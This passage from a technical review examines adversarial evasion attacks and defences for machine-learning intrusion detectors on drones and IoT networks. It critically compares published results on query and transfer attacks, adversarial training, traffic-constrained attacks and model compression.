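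Query-based attacks need no substitute. The attacker sends altered records to the real detector and learns from its answers. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) uses the detector's scores to estimate the gradient, one feature at a time:

ĝₖ = (f(x + h·eₖ) − f(x − h·eₖ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's objective, computed from the scores, and h·eₖ is a small change to feature k. With 65 features, each estimate of the full gradient takes 130 queries. The boundary attack requires less information because it uses only whether the detector raised an alarm.

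The table gives the percentage of attack records that each model detected.

| Detector | FDI, undisguised | FGSM and BIM (transfer) | C&W (transfer) | Boundary (queries) | ZOO (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| SVM | 95.9 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 40.5 | 36.1 |
| Feedforward network | 99.4 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 47.5 |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 | 54.2 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
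| LSTM | 99.6 | 68.6 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 32.0 |

Aboelmagd and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that query-based attacks consistently do more harm than transfer attacks. The feedforward network resisted the boundary attack, which is query-based, better than either kind of transfer attack, and ZOO did only slightly more harm than the transferred C&W attack on the LSTM. ZOO, which uses scores, did more harm than the decision-only boundary attack on every model except the forest. *CITADEL* (2026) reports a starker contrast between score-based and decision-only attacks on a detector of radio jamming in industrial networks. A score-based attack evaded the detector more often than gradient attacks with full knowledge of the model, while an attack that saw only the decisions never succeeded. An IDS that keeps its scores private therefore gives an attacker less information to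 use.

Aboelmagd and colleagues also consider query-based attacks the more realistic threat. How realistic they are depends on where the attacker can send the queries. A detector on a flying drone does not need to return scores to strangers, and hundreds of probing records might set off its alarm. But an attacker who bought the same drone with the same software could probe it for as long as they liked.

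### What the detection rates measure

The forest's detection rate collapsed to about 9% of records under every attack, including ZOO. This is odd because ZOO should have had almost no gradient to follow. The forest has only five trees of depth two, so it compares features with at most 15 thresholds, and its score changes only when a feature crosses one of them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this problem on XGBoost, another tree-based model, where ZOO's alterations amounted to random noise.

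The way the study constructs its evasion records may explain this. Aboelmagd and colleagues describe evasion as disguising an attack, but their formulas alter a benign record. If the experiment followed the formulas, the evasion records contained no forged flight data, and a detector that classified them as benign was arguably right. That would weaken every result in the table except those in the first column.

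The convolutional network's false alarm rate is also puzzling, because it was 9.9% of benign records in the undisguised test, 39.5% in the C&W test and 0.2% in the ZOO test. A fixed model classifies the same benign records the same way, whatever attacks accompany them. Either the benign records or the model's settings must therefore have differed between tests, so the columns may not be strictly comparable.

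A third doubt concerns the high starting figures. The label applies to a whole flight, and the features include frame numbers and timestamps. If records from one flight appeared in both the training and test data, a model could have learned to recognise the flight instead of the attack. Aboelmagd and colleagues describe a 70/10/20 split that appears to be random, and they don't mention keeping records from the same flight together.

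### Could the alterations occur in flight?

The attacks had a budget of 0.5. Each feature is standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the attacker could move every feature by up to half a standard deviation. If the x coordinate has a standard deviation of 60 units, for example, the attacker could shift it by up to 30, a tenth of the mat's width. Aboelmagd and colleagues chose this budget to keep readings within their normal range, which is reasonable for a single sensor.

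Changing 65 features at once is harder. A hardware address identifies a device, so moving it by half a standard deviation produces the address of some other device or of none. Sequence numbers increase in whole steps. The controller computes the Kalman residuals from other readings, so an attacker can't set them independently.

Successive records also have to be consistent with each other. If the attack shifts the position by +30 units in one record and −30 in the next, a tenth of a second later, the drone appears to jump 60 units, which is about 60 centimetres on this mat. That implies a speed of about 6 metres per second, while the speed reading may have hardly changed. A simple consistency check would catch this mismatch. Many of the tested alterations were therefore probably not physically feasible, and the study applied them only to stored records, without testing them in flight.

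Physical limits don't make a detector safe, though. *SLEIGHT*, by Asif, Veksler and colleagues, kept false readings within such limits in closed-loop tests, and four different IDSs still raised no alarm most of the time.

### A detector that learns only normal flight

Aboelmagd and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work. Richeson and colleagues, whose study produced that team's training data, propose a sturdier detector but didn't use adversarial training either. They chained a Transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against each other, to an LSTM and trained the ensemble to compress and reconstruct benign records alone. A large reconstruction error triggers an alarm, on the assumption that the model reconstructs only familiar data well.

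The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two ordinary classifiers on the combined features.

| Detector | FDI, undisguised | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.4 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| Transformer | 98.9 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |

The ensemble lost far less accuracy under evasion, but scored about four points lower on undisguised attacks. It is unclear how hard the test was. Richeson and colleagues describe attacks that raise a classifier's loss on a labelled record, but the ensemble uses reconstruction error instead of labels. An attacker who targeted that error might do better. The researchers did not test query-based attacks.

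They also give no false alarm rate, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone. The alarm threshold is the median reconstruction error plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the errors). If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 2% of benign records would trigger a false alarm.

### Detectors trained on adversarial examples

Asif, Rahman and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, did train on adversarial examples. Their detector also works by reconstruction, and reads 21 features from flight logs, such as position, speed and the quality of the GPS signal. They first added synthetic data from a generative adversarial network, aimed at records near the alarm threshold. Then they added a term to the training loss for adversarial examples:

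(1/N) · Σᵢ reconstruction error(xᵢ) + λ · penalty(X_adv)

where X_adv is the set of adversarial examples and λ sets their weight. They used FGSM and PGD and tested on the same two attacks. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on ordinary GPS spoofing.

| Training | Detected under FGSM | Detected under PGD | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 63% | 5.23% |
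| With synthetic data | 68% | 99% | 1.54% |
| With synthetic data and adversarial examples | 94% | 99% | 0.42% |

The adversarial examples added the last 26 points of accuracy against FGSM but none against PGD, where the gain had already come from synthetic data. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy under FGSM was only 69%. A budget of 0.5 is much larger here than in the Tello study, because each feature runs from 0 to 1 and 0.5 is half that range.

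Two things make these results less convincing. First, PGD did less damage than FGSM to the ordinary detector, although a well-run PGD attack should do at least as much. It may have taken too few steps, in which case the 99% is weak evidence of robustness. Second, each reported false positive rate equals 100% minus the accuracy, to within rounding. The final model, for example, had an accuracy of 99.57% and a reported false positive rate of about 0.43%. The reported rates may therefore be overall error rates, which include missed attacks, and the real rate of false alarms could be higher or lower.

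Newer studies report similar gains. In *Robust Attacks Detection Model for Internet of Flying Things*, Gaber, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for drone networks against FGSM, BIM and C&W. A random forest did best, with up to 96.5% accuracy across ordinary and adversarial attacks. In *GIIDS-AR*, Kabir, Mowla and colleagues (2026) used telemetry from several kinds of drone, both real and simulated. Before adversarial training, accuracy dropped to 72% under black-box attack, and recall dropped to 49.9% under white-box attack. After training, they report 99.0% accuracy and a 99.8% F1 score, which combines precision and recall. These two figures can't come from the same two-class test, because a detector that is wrong on 1% of records has an F1 score of at most 99.5%.

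Neither study's headline results include a false alarm rate. None of these experiments clearly tests an adversarially trained detector against query-based attacks, even though one such attack, ZOO, was the most damaging on three of the five undefended Tello detectors and nearly tied for most damaging on a fourth. Kabir and colleagues may have used queries in their black-box attacks, which they list separately from transfer attacks.

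### Attacks and merely unusual flights

A detector that flags everything unfamiliar will also flag a gust of wind, a heavy load or a weak Wi-Fi signal. Khanfor and colleagues note that a drone's own movement can produce false alarms on patrol flights. At ten records per second, a false alarm rate of 0.42% would mean about 50 false alarms in a 20-minute flight. A false alarm on an office network mostly wastes an analyst's time, but a drone may react to one at once. Asif and colleagues warn that needless countermeasures could disable the drone's navigation and cause a crash. A drone should stop relying on GPS when the signal is being spoofed, but if it does so because it mistakes a gust for spoofing, it loses the GPS it needs to hold its course.

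Panda and Guo (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, tried to tell the two situations apart. They trained an IDS on the public Tello data used for the transfer attacks, and it classified every test record correctly. They then trained a generator network to alter attack records until the IDS classified them as benign. This succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes of at most 3% of each feature's range, and nearly always when the limit was 4%.

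Their defence leaves the IDS as it is and adds a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that estimates how probable a record x is for a given class c, such as benign flight or replay attack. It draws k possible compressed codes zᵢ for the record and averages

p(x | c) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ p(x, zᵢ | c) / q(zᵢ | x, c)

where q is the distribution from which it draws the codes. The score is the negative logarithm of this estimate, so improbable records score high. It separated adversarial records from unusual ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of nearly 0.99. In other words, given one record of each kind, it would rank them in the right order about 99% of the time. Two older scores did worse.

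Unlike adversarial training, the generative model needs no examples of evasion, so it isn't tied to particular attacks. But Panda and Guo's "unusual" records were attack records with random noise added, not records of unusual flights, and an operator would still want the IDS to flag them. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, whereas the adversarial alterations stayed within 0.01 to 0.1, so the model may have separated large disturbances from small ones. A gust changes tilt, speed and position together, according to the drone's dynamics, so its effect could look quite different from random noise.

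The model also needs a class label as input. In flight nobody knows the true class, and an IDS that has just been fooled would supply the label "benign". Panda and Guo didn't test an attacker who knows about the second model and fools the IDS while keeping the score in the normal range. Harmless flights in strong wind or with a heavy load would be a better test of whether the method can avoid false alarms.

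## Intrusion detection in IoT network traffic

While a drone's IDS monitors one aircraft, a single IDS in a home, hospital or factory may monitor the traffic of hundreds of cheap devices. Many such systems use flow records, which summarise an exchange between two devices in a few dozen numbers, such as how long it lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and which ports the devices used. The model classifies each record as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. To evade detection, an attacker has to change the traffic so that the record of a password-guessing attack, for example, is classified as benign.

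*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) observes that defences for machine-learning-based intrusion detection systems rely heavily on adversarial training, which often adapts poorly to new attacks. Its measured effectiveness depends heavily on how researchers test it.

### Retraining on FGSM copies

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, applied the usual form of adversarial training to an XGBoost detector, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a public set of 13 million flow records with one benign class and nine kinds of attack. They trained the detector on 9.1 million records, used FGSM to make altered copies of those records, gave each copy its original's label, and trained again on the originals and copies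 together.

After retraining, the detector's score on FGSM-altered copies of the test records rose from 39.4% to 94.6%, while its score on the unaltered records fell from 95.4% to 95.3%.

The recovery is nearly complete, but the test used the same attack as the training. Like Mądry and colleagues' image networks, the detector may have learned to recognise the pattern FGSM produces. Suppose ε is 0.05 and some feature is exactly 0 in most real records. In the adversarial copies it becomes 0.05 or −0.05, values that real traffic may rarely contain. The direction of the change can also reveal the label, because FGSM uses the correct label to choose it. With a linear detector, for example, FGSM moves a given feature one way in every normal record and the other way in every attack record. A retrained model could therefore infer the label from the alteration alone. An attack that moves features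 by varying amounts does not leave this pattern, so the model would have to classify the record from the traffic itself.

Gurung and colleagues don't check whether their detector learned to recognise FGSM copies. It lost only about 0.1 points on unaltered records, whereas image classifiers usually lose several points when they become robust. The small loss could mean that it did, although flow records may also be easier to defend than photographs.

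It is also unclear where the gradients came from, since XGBoost's decision trees give FGSM none to follow. The usual solution is to compute the adversarial copies on a neural network and transfer them to the trees, but Gurung and colleagues don't mention such a network. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did use one in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They computed FGSM examples on a convolutional network and tested them on a random forest that had scored 99.98% on unaltered IoT traffic. With a budget of only 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell by 73 points, while the convolutional network still scored 95.5%. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the forest's thresholds, since a change of 0.01 can move a record at 0.495 across a split at 0.5.

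Even a test against a second attack can mislead. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* includes a small experiment in which a neural network was trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.10 and tested against FGSM and PGD at 0.15. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 94.5% to 99.9% under FGSM and from 99.4% to 99.9% under PGD. But PGD, normally the stronger attack, did almost no damage to the undefended network, whereas in the review's other test on ToN-IoT it almost completely defeated the classifier with a third of the budget. PGD was probably badly configured in this experiment, in which case the trained network's high accuracy against it is little evidence of robustness.

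Alatawi (2026) makes a broader comparison in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, using eight attacks and fifteen detectors on a mixture of IoT and ordinary traffic. On average, 41% of the altered attack records passed as normal. An adversarially trained ensemble, which sorts records into normal, attack and adversarial, reduced this to 3%. However, the adversarial examples all came from one substitute network, so the ensemble may have learned to recognise that network's examples in particular. Alatawi limits the claim to transfer attacks, and testing only with these can make a defence look stronger than it is.

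A detector can also have high overall accuracy while missing most records of one class. In unaltered traffic, Gurung and colleagues' detector found only 30% of man-in-the-middle records, in which an intruder secretly relays messages between two devices. After retraining, it found 28% of the FGSM copies of these records. Only 2,317 of the 3.9 million test records belong to this class, so missing most of them barely lowers overall accuracy.

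### Detectors that learn from a stream

IoT traffic changes as people add devices and update software, so a detector trained only once goes out of date. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) therefore hardened five detectors that keep learning. Each detector classifies a new record, trains on it, and then trains on an altered version of it. All five consist of decision trees that grow as data arrive.

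In this study, the attacker's budget limits the share of features it can change, but not how much it can change each one. At a budget of 1.00, it can change every feature. The scores of the two best adversarially trained detectors, Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches, fell only from 0.993 to 0.985 at that budget. Without adversarial training, their scores fell from 0.996 to 0.834 and from 0.994 to 0.914, respectively. The other three adversarially trained detectors scored between 0.933 and 0.963 at the same budget.

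The attack had no effect on any hardened detector at a budget of 0.05. It reached its full effect at 0.10, and raising the budget tenfold from there changed nothing. This is because the attack tries moving one feature at a time up or down by a fifth of its range, and keeps a change only if it flips the detector's label from right to wrong.

For example, a detector might take three features between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm when their sum exceeds 1.5. An attack record of (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) sums to 2.0. The search lowers the first feature by 0.2, but the sum is still 1.8 and the alarm still sounds, so it restores the feature. The same happens with the second and third features. The search ends with the original record and counts the detector as having withstood the attack. But lowering all three features by 0.2 together gives 1.4, and the record passes as benign. The search never tries this combination,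 although a budget of 1.00 allows it.

An attacker who could see the detector's score would have kept the first change, because it moved the sum in the right direction, and would have succeeded on the third. An attacker who could see only the label could use the boundary attack from the Tello tests, which doesn't depend on finding a single decisive feature.

The search also stops once a change succeeds, since the label can't become any more wrong. It therefore never changes more than one feature of a record, at any budget. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the plateau as a sign of a limited search. If a budget of 0.05 was too small for one change and 0.10 was enough, the detectors had between 10 and 19 features. The attacker could have changed all of them at a budget of 1.00, but changed at most one.

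The same search produced the training examples. When no single change fooled the current model, training repeated the unaltered record. The detectors were therefore never trained on records with two or more altered features, and the 0.985 measures resistance only to the kind of single-feature change used in training.

The final test also reused records that the detectors had already been trained on. Each numerical feature has only two possible altered values, so some test examples may have been exact copies of training examples. The study measures accuracy on new records as they arrive in the stream, but only on unaltered ones. On these records, the adversarially trained versions of the two best detectors were less accurate and more erratic than the ordinary versions. They also triggered fewer warnings that the traffic had changed, but Nwokoye and colleagues caution against treating this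 as an advantage when accuracy had dropped.

### Harmless messages that raise alarms

Those attacks make malicious traffic look benign. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, instead made harmless traffic look malicious. In their scenario, a compromised factory sensor keeps sending its normal readings over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in industry, but adds blank spaces that change the messages' length and the names under which the sensor publishes them. The messages remain valid, and a real MQTT server in the laboratory accepted them.

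Four published detectors classified every ordinary MQTT message correctly, but three of them raised an alarm on every padded message and the fourth on 80%, usually with high confidence. All four were trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial traffic in which MQTT makes up about a fifth of the benign packets and none of the attacks. Their training data therefore covered only a narrow range of MQTT messages. In feature space, the padded messages were about five times as far from the ordinary ones as real attacks were, in a region where the training data contained no benign examples.

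Ahsan and Liu measured the delay such false alarms cause by simulating a security team that was already working close to capacity and investigated alerts in order of arrival. Adding false alerts to the queue raised the combined waiting time of the genuine ones over a day from 9.49 to 11.41 hours. An attacker could send padded messages from one device to delay the response to an intrusion through another.

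As a defence, Ahsan and Liu added padded messages labelled "benign" to the training data. They tried 5, 10 and 25 padded messages for every 100 ordinary MQTT messages. Even 5 per 100 were enough for the detectors to classify padded messages correctly. The detectors' performance on real attacks also changed, in some cases drastically. The table gives recall, the percentage of an attack's records that the detector classified correctly, for four kinds of attack.

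| Detector | Attack | Before | 5 per 100 | 10 per 100 | 25 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | Password guessing | 14 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| DCNNBiLSTM | SQL injection | 92 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| DCNNBiLSTM | Port scanning | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCNNBiLSTM | Uploading | 46 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | Password guessing | 16 | 88 | 89 | 62 |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | SQL injection | 91 | 20 | 19 | 44 |
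| SF-CNN-LSTM | Port scanning | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | Uploading | 48 | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | Password guessing | 80 | 80 | 73 | 36 |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | SQL injection | 58 | 58 | 66 | 99 |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | Port scanning | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | Uploading | 67 | 67 | 66 | 67 |

SQL injection inserts database commands through a web form, port scanning looks for ways into a device, and uploading plants a malicious file. The fourth detector isn't in the table because its overall accuracy fell to about 52%, even with the smallest share of padded messages. Ahsan and Liu suspect that its 18 features gave it too little information, since the other detectors use 46 to 49.

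DCNNBiLSTM's overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because benign records make up 71% of its test set and it still classified almost all of them correctly. Large changes in its accuracy on individual attacks also partly cancelled out. With 10 padded messages per 100, it correctly classified about 7,400 fewer SQL injection records and about 7,500 more password-guessing records.

### Overlapping classes

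That near-perfect exchange suggests that the detector can barely distinguish the two attacks. Before retraining, DCNNBiLSTM classified 7,761 of the 9,987 password-guessing records as SQL injection. Afterwards it classified 8,866 of them correctly, but it also put about 73% of the SQL injection records in the password class. It evidently assigns most records of both kinds to the same class, which gives that class a high recall and the other a low one.

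The sum of a detector's recalls for password guessing and SQL injection shows how well it separates the two attacks. A detector that could not tell them apart and labelled a share p of all their records "password guessing" would have recalls of p and 100% − p, which add up to 100%. Perfect separation would give 200%. For DCNNBiLSTM, the sum was 106% before retraining and 103%, 108% and 100% afterwards. For SF-CNN-LSTM, it was 107% before and 108%, 108% and 106% afterwards. For CNN-LSTM-GRU, it stayed between 135% and 139%, even though with the largest share of padded messages its recall for password guessing fell to 36% and its recall for SQL injection rose to 99%. Retraining moved the boundary through the region where the two attacks overlap, in different directions for different detectors, but barely changed how well they separated the attacks.

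After retraining, DCNNBiLSTM misclassified practically all port-scanning records as one type of denial-of-service flood, up from about half before. Its recall for that flood was already 100%, so no gain could offset the loss, and the sum of the two recall percentages fell from 151 to 100. The two attacks plausibly overlap because both can involve many short connection attempts. Ahsan and Liu point out that a shortage of examples doesn't explain the loss, because four other attack classes had fewer examples than port scanning and the model still detected attacks from each of them.

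The padded messages overlapped mainly with the uploading class, and DCNNBiLSTM had labelled all the ones it got wrong as uploading. Training the detectors to treat that region as benign may explain why recall for uploading fell from 46% to 37%, but not why password guessing and SQL injection changed places. The study includes no control in which the detectors retrain without padded messages, so the retraining itself could be responsible. Chance alone is an unlikely cause, because all six retrained versions of DCNNBiLSTM and SF-CNN-LSTM moved in the same direction. But a difference between the original training procedure and the new one would also have affected all six, and it would explain why 5 padded messages per 100 did about as much harm as 25.

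The misclassified attacks still raised an alarm, but were labelled as the wrong type of attack. DCNNBiLSTM's precision for the benign class remained at 100% to the nearest whole number, so it must have classified fewer than 1,400 of the 109,135 attack records as benign. These errors therefore matter little to an operator who only needs to know that something is wrong, but they matter more where the response depends on the type of attack. For example, a team that believes it faces a flood may limit traffic while an intruder who was scanning ports exploits the weakness the scan found.

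Retraining seems to have harmed CNN-LSTM-GRU the least, since its recall hardly changed with the smallest share of padded messages. Ahsan and Liu then gave the detectors padded messages with new topic names (the labels under which a device publishes its readings), assembled from words in existing names. DCNNBiLSTM and SF-CNN-LSTM still classified all of these messages as benign, but CNN-LSTM-GRU classified only 34.7% as benign and raised false alarms on the rest. It had apparently learned to recognise the padded messages in its training data, but not that padded messages in general are harmless.

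Evasion attacks also affect some classes far more than others. In Raj and colleagues' tests of undefended detectors, the F1 score for reconnaissance attacks, such as port scans, fell by up to 78%, while that for brute-force attacks fell by only 0.04% under similar alterations. Some rare classes became undetectable. Evaluations therefore need to report results for each class before and after adversarial training, and macro-F1, which counts every class equally, is a better single figure than accuracy.

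### Changes that leave the traffic working

The padded messages were real packets that a server accepted. Most of the other attacks so far changed rows in a table, and many of the changed rows describe traffic that nobody could send. Raj and colleagues' features include a timestamp and an identification number for each flow. If FGSM altered those, part of the random forest's collapse comes from changes an attacker can't make, because the monitoring equipment sets the timestamps. Nwokoye and colleagues' attack doesn't check that whole numbers stay whole or that related features stay consistent.

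Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, states that attacks of this kind, including the study's own, reveal a weakness in the model, but that further work is needed to show that a device could generate traffic matching the altered record.

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker is an outsider who controls the sending device. They sort the features of flow records by what this attacker can influence.

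| Attacker's influence | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration of the flow, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Only through the features above | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second overall and in each direction |
| None | Packets and bytes sent in reply, protocol, port numbers |

The attacker can wait a little longer between packets, send an extra one or pad a packet with meaningless bytes, and the attack still works. Features calculated from packet timing, counts and sizes must then change to match. Suppose a flow lasts 2 seconds with 10 packets in each direction, so the overall rate is 10 packets per second. If the attacker stretches it to 2.5 seconds, the rate must fall to 8. FGSM treats duration and rate as independent and might raise both without changing the packet count, which would describe an impossible flow. These limits come from network protocols and arithmetic, whereas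 in a water plant they also come from physics.

The sorting of features is somewhat idealised, since a sender can often choose its own source port, for example, and extra packets may prompt extra replies. Still, it reduces the perturbation set from thirteen freely variable features to three, with the rest fixed or dependent on them. An attacker may be able to change those three by far more than a typical ε, because adding half a second to a flow takes almost no effort.

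### A black-box test with realistic traffic

Debicha and colleagues used these limits in an attack on detectors built with decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a record by the most similar ones in its training data. They split two public IoT datasets in half. The defender trained detectors on one half, and the attacker trained substitute detectors on the other. The attack moves a malicious flow's duration, packet count and byte count in small steps towards the average for benign traffic until the substitute classifies the flow as benign. The attacker then tries the modified flow on the defender's detector.

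Unlike Nwokoye and colleagues' search, this one tries every combination of its three features, so it would find the evasion in the three-feature example, where no single change is enough. In practice, changing one feature was often enough. For denial-of-service attacks, the successful alterations mostly changed only the duration, and on one dataset the average change was between about 0.1 and 1 second.

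The attack succeeded despite the limits on the attacker. Before it, the detectors' precision, recall and F1 scores all exceeded 90%. Afterwards, XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on the other. Detection of backdoor traffic, which gives an intruder continued access to a device, fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four detectors.

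The defence in this study is a filter in front of the IDS that is meant to detect and remove altered flows. It consists of thirteen small detectors, one for each feature, which vote on every flow. Debicha and colleagues trained it on flows altered by their own attack method and compared two rules for combining the votes. The table gives detection rates (%) under attack, averaged over the four substitutes.

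| Defender's detector | No filter | Filter, Bayesian rule | Filter, Dempster–Shafer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 49 | 68 | 68 |
| Random forest | 53 | 67 | 70 |
| Decision tree | 52 | 60 | 63 |
| XGBoost | 64 | 70 | 74 |

Between 26% and 40% of the altered attacks still got through, although the filter had trained on the same kind of alteration. One likely reason is that each small detector checks only one number. The attack moves every number towards its benign average, so an altered duration looks ordinary by itself. Any trace of the alteration is more likely to be in the combination of numbers, such as a flow that lasts as long as a normal one but carries far fewer replies.

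When the attacker's substitute model was a random forest, the decision tree's detection rate unexpectedly fell from 50% to 39% after the Bayesian filter was added. A filter that only removes traffic shouldn't cause an unchanged IDS to miss more attacks, so the two rounds may have differed in some other way, or the rate may cover only the flows that passed the filter. Debicha and colleagues also don't report how much benign traffic the filter rejects. They say the defence preserves performance on normal traffic because the IDS stays the same, but a filter that blocks harmless flows would still disrupt the network. The filter also makes classification take about 2.3 times as long, which matters more on a small device such as a Raspberry Pi than on a server.

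Debicha and colleagues did not test adversarial training, which they consider too demanding in computing power and too damaging to accuracy on benign traffic. Their altered flows would make better training examples than FGSM copies because they stay within at least the main limits on real traffic. It is an open question whether a detector trained on these flows would miss fewer of them than the filter does. A fair comparison would let the attacker prepare new flows against each finished defence, since Debicha and colleagues tested the filter only on flows that the attacker had prepared without knowing about it.

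## Detectors on small devices

Debicha and colleagues' filter more than doubled the time needed to classify a flow. A server can handle the extra work, but many IoT detectors run on a home router, a Raspberry Pi or a microcontroller (a single chip that often has less than a megabyte of memory). Adversarial training can burden such a device because computing adversarial examples slows training, and robustness may require a larger model, which takes up more memory and responds more slowly. Someone also has to retrain the detector when attackers change their methods.

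### Eleven passes instead of one

Ordinary training makes one forward pass per batch to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps makes eleven of each, ten to compute the adversarial examples and one to update the parameters.

Adversarial training adds computation only during training. The trained model needs the same memory and time to classify a record as an ordinary model with the same layers. A company that trains one detector on a server and copies it to 1,000 devices therefore runs the extra passes only once per update. If an ordinary update takes 10 minutes and an adversarial one takes 110, the server runs for an additional 100 minutes. If every device trains its own detector at that speed, training takes nearly 1,700 additional hours across the fleet for every update, and each device has to keep checking traffic while it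 trains.

One-step attacks shorten training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same image network with more than twenty methods. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took about 7,000 seconds and FGSM training about 2,000, so PGD took 3.5 times as long. Counting passes through the network would give a ratio of 5.5 for ten-step PGD (11 passes against 2). Loading images and other fixed work lower the ratio, and Pan and Yao don't say how many PGD steps they used.

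The network scored 37.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after plain FGSM training and 50.5% after the best version of PGD training. But LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds.

One-step training can also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness drops to almost nothing partway through training while accuracy on clean images stays high. A one-step method called ELLE averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Under 50-step PGD, the same three networks averaged 47.2% with a standard deviation of only 8.8 points, so a PGD test would have missed much of the collapse. A device that retrains itself unattended would need a strong attack test after every update, which adds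 further computing time.

### Whether robustness needs a larger model

Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training, which suggests that robustness needs spare capacity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula to image models of many sizes:

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers attack success by about 13 points, and each doubling by about 4. But the formula averages over disturbances such as noise, masks and corrupted images, and is weak evidence about PGD. The models also range from tens of millions to about a billion parameters, whereas a detector for a small device may have 30,000.

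A network's design can matter more than its size. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks to recognise vehicles in radar images, a task for small satellites and other craft with limited computing power. (Their method is also called ARMOR, but is unrelated to ARMOR-flight or ARMOR-aerial.) Under PGD, AlexNet, an older 228 MB network, classified 75.4% of images correctly, while Two-Stream, a 1 MB network designed for radar images, scored 83.8%.

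### Compressing a robust model

Engineers usually shrink a model before installing it on a small device. Pruning removes weights or whole groups of them. Quantisation stores each remaining number in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32.

The linear model from the first section shows why 8 bits often suffice. After one adversarial training step, its weights were (2.154, −0.641, 0.551) and its score on the example was 0.59. The worst alteration lowered that score by 0.335, leaving a margin of about 0.25. An 8-bit format with 127 steps on each side of zero has a step size of 2.154/127, or about 0.017. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, and the score by less than 0.01. A 4-bit format has only seven steps on each side, so rounding could change the score by up to 0.12, about half the margin.

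Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured the effect on their radar classifiers. They trained with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tested with 20-step PGD. The pruning program removed one channel (a group of weights that produces one output map) at a time, choosing channels whose removal would save a lot of computation but that seemed to matter little to the model's output. After ten more rounds of adversarial training, they stored each weight in 8 bits. The delays in the table are for one image on the ZCU104, a small board with a programmable chip.

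| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 32-bit | 97.6% | 75.7% | 1.96 MB | not measured |
| Attn-CNN | 8-bit | 97.0% | 75.3% | 0.72 MB | 17.4 ms |
| Attn-CNN | Pruned, 8-bit | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.54 MB | 5.0 ms |
| AlexNet | 32-bit | 92.3% | 75.4% | 228 MB | not measured |
| AlexNet | 8-bit | 92.1% | 74.7% | 57 MB | 2.6 ms |
| AlexNet | Pruned, 8-bit | 92.4% | 73.1% | 12.5 MB | 0.8 ms |
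| Two-Stream | 32-bit | 94.8% | 83.8% | 1.01 MB | not measured |
| Two-Stream | 8-bit | 94.7% | 83.3% | 0.25 MB | not measured |
| Two-Stream | Pruned, 8-bit | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.18 MB | not measured |

Compression lowered robust accuracy by at most 2.3 points. On a larger board, pruning the 8-bit models reduced the energy per image from 29 to 12 millijoules for Attn-CNN, from 25 to 6 for AlexNet and from 11 to 7 for Two-Stream.

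The losses are small partly because the program measured robustness after every removal and stopped once it had fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Pruning Attn-CNN for the shortest delay instead cut the delay to 3.3 milliseconds but lowered robust accuracy by about 5 points. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy, which fell by 0.4 points, would have missed this loss.

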